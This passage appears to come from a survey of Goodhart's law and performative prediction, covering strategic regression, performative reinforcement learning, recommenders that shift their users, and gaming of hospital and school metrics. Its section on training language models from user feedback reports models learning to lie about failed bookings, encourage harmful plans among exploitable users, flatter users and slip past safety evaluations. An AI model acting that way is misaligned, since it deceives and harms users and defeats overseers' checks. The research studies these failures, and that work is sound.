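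Miller and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem about a hypothetical procedure. Given data and how hard it is for people to change each variable, the procedure either finds a rule that incentivizes improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Someone who knew which variables were directly linked, but not which way the arrows pointed, could find every direction by running the procedure once per link. For a link between X and Y, they would name Y as the outcome and specify that people can change only X. If X causes Y, some rule works and the procedure finds it. If Y causes X, changing X does nothing to Y, so the procedure reports that no rule exists. Observational data alone generally isn't enough to recover the whole graph.

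The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. That holds for a broad class of models but not all. If Y equals X times independent noise with mean zero, X affects Y but no change to X changes the average of Y. The theorem also requires a procedure that succeeds for any outcome and any set of costs, whereas one insurer may find a good rule by luck without solving the general problem. Miller and colleagues write that these are "not hardness results per se" and conclude more modestly that attempts to reward improvement without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

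Miller and colleagues show that a rule based entirely on a non-causal feature can still produce improvement, so using only features that cause the goal is not the only remedy for gaming. In their example, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. In the effort model, this means θ is (0, 1) for X and Z. If C has determinant 1, people change X by −C₁₂, and the outcome Y changes by the same amount. C₁₂ is negative when raising X and Z together takes less effort than raising them separately. With the same rule and causal graph, Y rises by 0.5 when C₁₂ = −0.5 and falls by 0.5 when C₁₂ = +0.5.

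### Publishing rules as experiments

Miller and colleagues' argument concerns designers who have only observational data. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod point out in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) that a designer who publishes a rule and watches the response is running an experiment. Their model generalizes the effort model, in which one action can change several features at once, including some the designer never sees.

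They illustrate it with a car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. The licence and defensive driving each reduce accident costs by one unit, and the other two features have no direct effect. Buying a car makes people drive much more defensively, to protect their investment, while learning to ride a motorcycle makes them much more reckless. Minivan ownership is correlated with defensive driving in past data because worried parents buy minivans, but buying one doesn't make anyone safer.

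| Feature rewarded, with weight 1 | Feature's own effect on safety | Change in safety once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Car ownership | 0 | +2 |
| Minivan | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | +1 | −1 |

The licence is the only visible feature that affects safety, but rewarding it makes people less safe because the action that earns it also changes something hidden. Rewarding car ownership makes people safer, even though ownership itself has no effect on safety. A designer therefore needs to know the effect of the actions a rule encourages, which may be quite different from the effect of the feature it rewards.

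The algorithm of Shavit and colleagues measures the effect of those actions directly. The insurer first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome. It then publishes one rule for each visible feature and records how far the average moves. Here the changes are 2, 0 and −1, and the best rule has weights in those proportions, so it rewards ownership and penalizes the licence. The method takes one more round than there are visible features. The insurer can run the rounds at the same time on separate groups of customers, and it doesn't have to know what actions customers can take or how many features are hidden.

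The "best" rule here is the one with the highest average outcome among rules of the same size, measured as the sum of squared weights. An insurer might instead want accurate predictions, which minivans help with, or correct estimates of β, where only the licence has a real effect. Shavit and colleagues write that θ = β achieves all three aims when every feature is visible, but their own formula doesn't quite support this. In the savings model with β = (1, 1), a rule of size 1 in the direction of β raises the average outcome by 3.54, while the formula's best rule puts four times as much weight on texts as on savings and raises it by 4.12. The rule θ = β is optimal if the designer subtracts people's effort costs from the average outcome and doesn't fix the rule's size.

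If effort is uncorrelated with people's initial features, the prediction error is the sum of the error on the original population and the error in predicting how people's responses change the outcome. With the mixed savings rule, the score rises by 1.25 and the goal by 0.5, so the lender overestimates the average effect of the response by 0.75.

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) uses variation in published rules to estimate β. With one feature, the estimate is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the feature. Raising the weight on savings from 0 to 1 raises both savings and the outcome by 1, so the estimated effect is 1. Raising the weight on texts by the same amount raises texts by 4 but doesn't change the outcome, so the estimate is 0. This method works only if the rule affects the outcome solely through the recorded features. The motorcycle licence violates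 that condition, so its estimated effect would be −1 instead of +1.

Experiments also don't help if the records don't show which intervention produced which result. In Ashton's barometer experiment, DQN was the off-policy algorithm that learned from stored experience. It could press the button any number of times during training and still relied on the manufactured reading, while A2C did not. When Ashton let the algorithms see the true pressure, neither settled on pressing the button. With the pressure hidden, the mistake reduced DQN's average score to 2.05 points. Under Ashton's payoffs, a dog that never waited and wore a coat whenever the reading was low would have averaged 3.48.

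In a second experiment, Ashton made pressure persist from one period to the next with probability 0.75, so the current weather became a separate clue. DQN still learned to press the button in all ten runs and averaged 0.87 points, while A2C averaged 3.58. Ashton suspects A2C avoids the problem because all its recent data come from one policy, which implicitly carries the missing history of actions. The evidence comes from one toy problem with default settings, and Ashton didn't test this explanation. He expects hidden variables in almost any real application, and thinks their effects may last too long for a longer record of past actions to help.

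Experimenting on people has further drawbacks. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get worse while the designer tries out rules, and that each round lasts until the outcomes are known. The wait is tolerable for short-term loans but not for forecasts of whole careers. Their method also assumes that new people arrive in each round, so responses to earlier rules don't carry over.

### Predicting less well with causal features

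The graph is rarely known in advance. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* remarks that people get causality wrong even in policy systems simpler than the ones AI would act in. Even knowing the graph doesn't determine which features to use, because a non-causal feature may carry information that no causal feature does.

Suppose repayment ability is V = x₁ + h, where x₁ is a visible cause and h a hidden one, both with variance 1. A second visible feature x₂ equals h plus noise of variance 0.25. A lender who predicts V from x₁ alone has a mean squared error of 1. Adding x₂ with its best weight, 0.8, reduces the error to 0.2.

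Now suppose people inflate x₂ in proportion to its weight, and some find this much easier than others. Suppose also that the inflation has variance 4θ₂² and is unrelated to h, and that the lender subtracts the average inflation.

| Weight on x₂ | How the lender chooses it | Error before people respond | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Best fit to the reference data | 0.20 | 1.84 |
| 0.47 | Stable under retraining | 0.34 | 0.53 |
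| 0.40 | Lowest error after people respond | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Causal feature only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping x₂ is much better than using the original weight, but keeping it at a smaller weight is better still. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) develops this remedy, called flattening the rule. The designer commits to giving the data less weight than seems justified, so people manipulate less and the data become more informative. The commitment matters because at a weight of 0.40, refitting to the current data would always give a higher weight.

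Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, make the same objection to causal features, and add that people can manipulate most predictors with some effort. Excluding a predictor assumes that manipulating it takes no effort, and including it without adjustment assumes that manipulating it is impossible. They prefer to measure how hard each predictor is to manipulate, and did so in Kenya with a smartphone app that records phone use. Randomly assigned participants earned money for particular behaviours, such as making more calls in a week. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to manipulate than incoming. People also differed a great deal in how easily they changed their behaviour.

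The researchers then offered rewards to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. Explaining the rule to participants reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 17% on average, but reduced that of rules that accounted for how hard manipulation is by only 6%. This approach needs a model of how people respond, but no causal graph linking phone use to income. Its aim was to predict people's characteristics, not to improve them.

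### Gaming the measurement of a causal feature

Even when a feature has a real effect on the goal, the lender receives a report of it, and people may be able to change the report without changing the feature. Hennessy and Goodhart base their model on this difference between true and reported features. The outcome depends on the true features, but applicants who face the published rule submit altered ones.

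With quadratic costs, the average prediction is too high by θᵀC⁻¹θ, the proxy gain in the effort model. The savings-only rule is therefore off by 1 if applicants only overstate their savings, even though true savings cause repayment. If applicants can both save at a cost of 1 and forge statements at a cost of 0.25, they save one more unit and forge four, which raises the proxy by 5 and the goal by 1.

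When manipulation costs are equal across features, the error is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which ridge regression penalizes. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the error, but Hennessy and Goodhart propose a more exact correction. For each candidate set of weights, the statistician alters the training data the way people facing those weights would, then picks the weights that predict best on the altered data. If costs depend on the percentage by which people inflate a feature, the correction lowers the weights. Suppose the clean data support a weight of 1 and people inflate a feature by half its weight, so that a weight of 1 leads to 50% inflation. Publishing a weight of 0.73 leads to 37% inflation, so the effective weight on the uninflated feature is 0.73 × 1.37, or about 1.

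Hennessy and Goodhart also warn that standard cross-validation can't detect the problem, because the held-out data is as free of manipulation as the training data. Their correction requires known manipulation costs and fixes only the prediction. A statistician who ignores what applicants spend on manipulation will choose a weaker penalty than one who counts it.

### Causal structure and the strength of the law

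In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on selection, the strength of Goodhart's law depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error, though they expected feedback loops to make alignment particularly difficult. Majka and colleagues argue in a 2025 workshop paper that causal structure matters too, because a model that ignores it ends up with a misaligned proxy. Their formalism represents the goal, the proxy, the features the model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables. Because this kind of misalignment comes from what the model ignores, it can occur even if nobody responds to the deployed rule.

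In the effort model, structure can matter once people respond. The average change in the goal is βᵀC⁻¹θ, or its equivalent when some features are hidden, and it doesn't depend on the tails of the error. An insurer that doubles the reward for a motorcycle licence doubles the loss in safety from 1 to 2, even if every error in the model is normally distributed.

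## Feedback that accumulates over repeated deployment

The effort model assumes that people respond to a rule all at once. Applicants usually take longer, because they have to hear about a score and find out how to raise it. Each round's population therefore depends on both the current rule and the previous round's population.

The lender requires a good score, and 40% of applicants have bad scores and would default. Suppose that after each round, half of the people in this group who aren't yet gaming the score start to do so.

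| Round | Gaming share g | Share accepted | Repayment rate if accepted | Change from the reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Long run | 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

If the lender's trial covers only one round of responses, it shows a repayment rate of 0.57, and the score still seems better than lending at random. By round 4, the score is worse than lending at random. The population changed between rounds while the lender's rule stayed the same, so a distribution map, which gives one population per rule, can't describe these rounds.

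### Populations with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the present population d and the deployed rule θ to the next population:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

In one of their examples, a fraction δ of the population catches up with the current rule in each round, so Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ). The lender's table is the case δ = ½, where D(θ) is the population in which the whole group games. Setting δ = 1 gives the memoryless model.

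Their main assumption limits how strongly the next population can depend on the present one and on the rule:

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε·W₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below 1, repeated use of one rule brings the population to a single resting point, wherever it started, so damage is reversible. If the lender withdraws the score and applicants lose interest in gaming at the same speed, g halves every round. But if people who have learned to forge a score never stop, two populations with different numbers of forgers stay equally far apart after the lender withdraws the score. Then ε is at least 1 and the theory doesn't apply.

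For a loss with curvature γ and smoothness β, Brown and colleagues prove that retraining in every round converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. It converges to a stable pair, meaning a population that no longer changes under the deployed rule and a rule that has the lowest loss on that population. This condition is stricter than the one in the memoryless theorem, ε < γ/β. For squared error, where β = γ, it lowers the upper bound on ε from 1 to ½.

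The stricter condition is the old one applied to the long-run response. If d and d′ are the resting populations of two rules, the assumption above gives W₁(d, d′) ≤ ε·W₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖, and therefore

W₁(d, d′) ≤ [ε/(1 − ε)] · ‖θ − θ′‖

The condition ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β is equivalent to ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. Replacing ε with ε/(1 − ε) also changes the bound on the distance between stable and optimal rules from 2L_zε/γ to 2L_zε/[γ(1 − ε)].

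An example from the paper shows how measuring only the first round can mislead a developer. A rule predicts one number θ, and the next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the present outcome. With ε = 0.6, raising θ by 1 raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first round, which looks safe under the memoryless theorem. In the long run, the same change raises the outcome by 1.5. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 2.2, then 3.64, then 5.37, and the values never settle.

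A developer can also wait for the population to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues compared this schedule with immediate retraining in a simulation based on credit records, with three groups of applicants who responded to a new rule immediately, one round late or two rounds late. When the developer waited, the model converged after fewer retrainings at weak and moderate response strengths but took more rounds overall. Waiting did little for fairness, as the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds under immediate retraining, and 2.09% more under delayed retraining.

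Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is. Farina and Perdomo avoid this assumption by letting the population depend arbitrarily on the whole history of deployed rules. They call the deployed rules stable if no single fixed rule would have had a lower loss on the populations that actually arose. Like their memoryless result, this kind of stability doesn't stop gaming from spreading.

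### Policies that change their environment

In reinforcement learning, occupancy measures could account for feedback in the traffic simulator because the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states were the same for every policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) allows both to depend on the deployed policy. For example, pedestrians may start to behave differently around self-driving cars.

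Their smallest example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and b gives ½ + εθ. Always choosing b is stable, because both actions then give ½ and the agent can't gain by switching. Choosing a with probability ¼ is better. With ε = 0.2, a then gives 0.45 and b gives 0.55, for an average of 0.525. But an agent that retrains in this environment sees only that b gives a higher reward, so it switches to b entirely and its average reward falls back to ½.

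Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the agent's objective includes a large enough penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², where d is now the occupancy measure. Their sufficient condition is

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

Here S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy. For ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be about two million. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty of that size would far outweigh it. The condition may be much stricter than necessary. In grid-world tests with λ = 1, where other agents could override the learner's moves, retraining did not converge when those agents responded very sharply to the learner's policy.

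Later work extends the theorem. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, cover a standard model for problems with too many states to list. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment also depend on its own previous condition and finds that retraining converges under comparable requirements. The earlier methods all aim at stable policies, while *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes one that converges to the optimum. When the environment consists of people, though, the optimal policy may earn its reward by changing them.

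### Learning systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender system that predicts clicks can improve its performance by steering its user base to be easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a system to do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. The algorithm has an incentive to cause the shift whenever doing so would improve performance, but the incentive stays "hidden" if the training method can't learn to act on it.

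In the first of two small tests, a system predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best guess for both is 0. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. If the other number has variance 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 at the next step. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gives ½ more reward at the current step, but an agent that always defects averages −½ per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The agents train with a discount factor of zero, so they are meant to ignore later steps and defect.

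Ordinary training almost never exploited the shift in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often sacrificed present performance to improve their own future conditions, even though the loss and reward were unchanged. A learner that had improved its environment early in an interval scored well at the end, so the outer loop copied that learner.

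A longer time horizon only partly explains the effect, because it also appeared when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, and so tends to be in a better state. In support, they found that Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A developer therefore can't rule out the behaviour just by setting the discount factor to zero.

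They also simulated a news recommender. Showing a story to a type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top story interested them. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with the outer loop, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more shift above about 60% accuracy and less below it. Because the simulation was built so that recommendations change users' interests and return rates, it shows how a training method can amplify a shift, but not how large the shift is on any real platform.

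The mix of users can change even if no individual does. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) keeps each group's data fixed and lets the groups' shares of the population change in response to how accurate the classifier is for each group. This is a special case of the transition map in which only the groups' shares can change.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to the next. It brought both tests close to the ordinary level, although small populations with very frequent outer-loop steps still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the news simulation.

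### Judging a system that changes what people want

Shortening a system's horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks now but reduces trust later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. But longer horizons carry a risk too. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems with one irreversible change in the user, that a system optimizing moment-by-moment approval over a long enough horizon will make the change whenever doing so raises average approval in the long run.

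Success is harder to define when the goal itself can change. So far, the population has changed but the goal V has stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues also let the system influence the person's reward function. In their example, Bob at first values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 a round. Showing them to him once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at +100. The table shows the scores for a system that shows him conspiracy theories for ten rounds.

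| Whose judgement counts | Score | Weakness of this standard in general |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each round | 800 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob as he ends up | 1,000 | Ignores objections from before the change |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | Can lock in whatever he first wanted |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −1,000 | Gives up on improving people's natural development |
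| Every possible Bob, compared with inaction | Not allowed | May allow nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the first row, because they count each click when it happens. RLHF for language models resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it.

The result of optimizing for Bob's initial preferences depends on when the system starts interacting with him, even though this option seems safest. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him one, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Optimizing for initial preferences can even change a person's preferences away from the ones being served. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition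 makes him a poet and keeps him at it.

Most readers will side with the original Bob, but the mathematics doesn't justify that choice. If the ten rounds had consisted of exercise, which he dislikes until he gets used to it, the numbers could be the same, yet many people would side with the later Bob. Recording Bob's state of mind as a state variable, as the lender did with forged scores, helps predict what he will want but doesn't determine which of his wants should count.

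Inaction isn't neutral, because it favours whatever preferences people would have developed anyway. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is also useful partly because it changes people. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would.

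### Scoring a policy as if it had no influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) is part of a line of work that tries to remove the reward for influencing people. A path-specific objective scores a policy as if the policy did not influence users, but still counts its other effects. Carroll and colleagues group it with the standard in the table's fourth row, which judges each action by the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing.

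Suppose one feed gets 10 clicks a day and leaves its users unchanged. A second, more inflammatory feed gets 8 clicks on the first day but changes its users so that they click 15 times on the second day. Over two days, the inflammatory feed gets 23 clicks and the other gets 20. If the second day's score is instead based on the users' original interests, the inflammatory feed's total is 8 + 8 = 16, which is lower than the other feed's 20.

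The cut changes only how feeds are scored, so the selected feed can still change users. If the inflammatory feed had earned 11 clicks from unchanged users, it would also win under the path-specific objective, and showing it would still change users. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it.

For the lender, a score that ignores how applicants respond has two other drawbacks. The rule's measured gain is always the predicted 0.30, whether applicants game the rule or improve their finances. The lender therefore has no reason to provoke gaming, but the score also doesn't detect gaming or count the benefit when the rule helps people get their finances in order. A path-specific score can guide training, but someone still has to measure the actual outcome separately.

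Someone also has to estimate what users would have wanted without the system. That is difficult on a platform people have used for years, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that even defining inaction is hard in practice.

### Training language models on user feedback

Chatbot developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained open model, and used other language models to simulate users. In each iteration, the model held conversations with the simulated users, who rated them, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones. The 128,000 opening prompts covered therapy-style conversations, ticket bookings, advice about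 risky actions and political questions.

When all users gave feedback that a model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. In the booking task, the tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use among users who wanted approval for them.

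Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable, by describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Such behaviour is easy to miss, since a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with an exploitable user.

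Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't flag the trained models. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' scores on safety evaluations. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results mostly show a model over-optimizing a flawed signal. The simulated users rated answers the same way in the last iteration as in the first, so the model found weaknesses that were already there. The advice task comes closest to changing the users, since the model persuaded them to take a harmful action and the pleasant experience that followed raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, and the change lasted only one conversation.

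The same distinction applies to OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

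This is evidence of over-optimization. Users' ratings already favoured agreeable answers to some extent, and training gave those ratings more weight. To show that the model had also changed its users, OpenAI would have had to find that people who used the flattering version later rated flattery more highly than similar people who hadn't. Its explanation contained no such comparison, and the update was available too briefly to reveal much about effects that build up over months.

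## Cases in which a metric changes who or what is counted

To show that a metric has changed a population, researchers need to compare that population with one from a place or time in which nobody used the metric. They have done this for published surgical death rates, school tests and carbon credits. In each case, people responded partly by changing which patients, pupils or tonnes of gas were counted.

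| Case | Goal (V) | Proxy (U) | Reference population (P₀) | How the count changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital report cards | Survival and health of heart patients | Death rate after bypass surgery | Heart patients before publication | Surgeons operated on healthier patients |
| School accountability | What all pupils learn | Average score of the pupils whose results count | Pupils before the test had consequences | Schools exempted, reclassified or suspended low scorers |
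| Carbon credits | Emissions avoided | Waste gas destroyed | Waste gas that plants produced without credits | Plants produced more gas to destroy |

### Hospital report cards

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate among patients who had coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. They wanted to help patients choose good hospitals and give hospitals a reason to improve, but a surgeon can also lower a death rate by turning away patients who are likely to die.

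*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) measured how much more the treatment and health of heart patients changed in these two states than in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. The study used records from Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and estimated the severity of patients' illness from their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year.

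The study covered two overlapping groups, patients who had bypass surgery and patients who had heart attacks. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons have some choice over who gets it. A heart attack is an emergency, and the patient usually stays at whichever hospital they reach first. The outcomes of heart attack patients therefore include those of people who might need surgery, whether or not a surgeon accepted them.

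Relative to other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 3.7–5.3% less ill by these measures, while heart attack patients did not. The chance that a heart attack patient had bypass surgery within a year rose from a base of 13.1% by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on when one assumes the report cards took effect. The entire increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

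The report cards' apparent effect on survival depends on which group of patients one looks at. One-year mortality fell by a little over one percentage point among bypass patients. It rose by an estimated 0.45 points among heart attack patients, on a base of 33%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The harm was clearest among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to that of healthier patients, and the overall rate was only 9.4%. They also had more repeat heart attacks, and fewer of them received angioplasty, in which doctors widen a blocked artery with a balloon. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

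### How refusing patients lowers the published death rate

The survival rates of the two groups can move in opposite directions. By the covariance identity, the rate among people who get surgery, E_Q[V], equals the rate among everyone who might need it, E_D[V], plus the covariance between selection and survival. The state wants to raise E_D[V], but the report card shows E_Q[V], which a surgeon can raise by choosing patients with better prospects. That choice increases the covariance, so the "change in covariance" part of the three-part split is positive here, whereas gaming made it negative in the loan example.

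Suppose 1,000 people might need surgery, of whom 800 are fairly healthy and 200 are very ill. Surgery cuts the risk of death from 3% to 2% for the healthier patients and from 20% to 10% for the sicker ones.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients who have surgery | 500 | 600 |
| Sicker patients who have surgery | 150 | 50 |
| Death rate after surgery | 3.8% | 2.6% |
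| Deaths among all 1,000 people | 44 | 53 |

The surgeons perform the same number of operations with the same skill. The death rate for these operations falls by almost a third, but nine more people die overall.

Risk adjustment compares actual deaths with the number expected from the patients' condition. If the state records each patient's group, it expects 25 deaths after surgery in the first period and 17 in the second, and those are the actual numbers. The adjusted rate therefore stays the same. Better records remove the false improvement, but the nine extra deaths still don't appear, because most of the affected patients never had surgery.

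The density-ratio bounds also leave out the outcomes of people excluded from the measured population. A patient whom every surgeon turns away has w = 0, so that patient's outcome contributes nothing to E_Q[V]. This suits a lender who cares only about the loans it makes, but a health department is also responsible for people who don't get surgery.

Even with fuller risk adjustment, surgeons would still have reasons to avoid sick patients. They will usually know things about a patient that the database doesn't contain. Dranove and colleagues point out that two other problems would remain even if the adjustment were right on average. Weak surgeons do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide the difference by treating mostly healthy people. Sick patients' results also vary more, and when each surgeon performs few operations, a run of bad luck can ruin a reputation.

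Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. In the example, such a report would show deaths rising from 44 to 53. California and Wisconsin did report deaths by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that surgeons there had shifted towards healthier patients. Heart failure among heart attack patients even fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. But those report cards used cruder data, and surgeons may have given them less attention.

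Reweighting the old population would not have predicted the harm. Heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania did not become less ill relative to those elsewhere, so an analyst who reweighted the old records by illness would not have forecast the improvement or decline that followed. Patients with a given history fared differently because doctors now treated them differently. The old records also couldn't show how many patients surgeons would start turning away.

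### Did surgery also get better?

In earlier studies, researchers credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care. Peterson and colleagues, for example, estimated in 1998 that the death rate within 30 days of bypass surgery had fallen by 0.7 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall when they looked only at bypass patients, but they attribute it to surgeons choosing healthier patients.

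The death rate fell by roughly one percentage point both among bypass patients who had been in hospital the year before and among those who had not, so a change in the mix of those two groups can't explain much of the fall. Surgeons may have chosen patients using differences that past admissions don't reveal, which is plausible because they examine the patients. But surgery may also have improved, and these figures don't settle whether the fall came from patient selection, better surgery or both.

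The heart attack figures can't rule that out either. About 13% of these patients had bypass surgery within a year. If the death rate from surgery fell by one percentage point, the death rate in the whole group would fall by about 0.13 points, which is less than half the standard error of the estimate.

Surveys of doctors also give mixed results. In one, 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass because of the report cards, while other surveys suggest that report cards had little effect on decisions. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), later work by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better quality when report cards are public. It adds that patients and surgeons choose each other at the same time, which makes the two choices hard to separate.

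Dranove and colleagues also found signs that patients' choices brought some benefit. After the report cards came out, teaching hospitals, which they treat as a rough stand-in for high-quality ones, received a larger share of the sicker heart attack patients. They warn that their data cover at most the first four years. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might stop doing bypasses and others might improve. The evidence that surgeons selected patients is therefore stronger than the evidence that the report cards were harmful in the long run.

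### Pupils whose scores don't count

A school can raise its average score by teaching better or by keeping low scorers out of the average. Florida introduced a new statewide test in the 1996–97 school year and used the results to identify failing schools. Pupils in most disability categories did not count towards a school's results, and schools had some discretion over which pupils they placed in those categories.

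Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six Florida counties between 1991 and 1999, using more than four million yearly records. They compared the same pupils before and after the test began, to keep lasting differences between pupils from distorting the result. In the simplest comparison, the test raised the chance that a pupil was in an exempt category by 5.6 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 8.9%.

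That estimate is probably too high, since the rate had already climbed from 7.3% to 8.8% before the test. Once Figlio and Getzler allow for a general trend, the effect is 1.0 percentage points for better-off pupils and 4.9 for pupils poor enough to qualify for free school lunches. When they use only the two counties with data on earlier test scores and allow each group its own trend, the effects are 1.2 points for better-off pupils and 2.8 for poorer ones. The larger figures are hard to reconcile with the raw data, in which the overall rate rose by only two points in the three years after the test began.

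The timing within pupils' school careers is more convincing. Fourth grade was the first grade in which the results had consequences for schools. Among free-lunch pupils not yet in an exempt category in third grade, the share who moved into one by fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. Better-off pupils showed no such rise, and neither group showed a clear change at the other primary grades that Figlio and Getzler examined. Schools with many poor children, which had more reason to fear a bad result, also reclassified more pupils.

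According to Figlio and Getzler, Julie Cullen and Randall Reback showed that schools in Texas also shaped the pool of tested pupils. Their evidence came from jumps in the state's reward system, where a small difference in results could change a school's reward. A separate study, summarized in Cloaking Inequity's *Accountability Texas-style* (2012), found that primary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers through special education, language exemptions and missing scores. It also found that gains on the state test did not show up on another test that had no consequences for schools, and that more secondary pupils repeated ninth grade or disappeared from the rolls.

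Schools could also keep a pupil away on test day by suspending them. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that David Figlio examined 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools in which exactly two pupils were suspended. Comparing two pupils in the same incident helps control for differences in the offence. Schools gave low scorers longer suspensions all year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period. A long suspension could make a pupil miss both the test and the make-up date, according to University of Florida's *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006).

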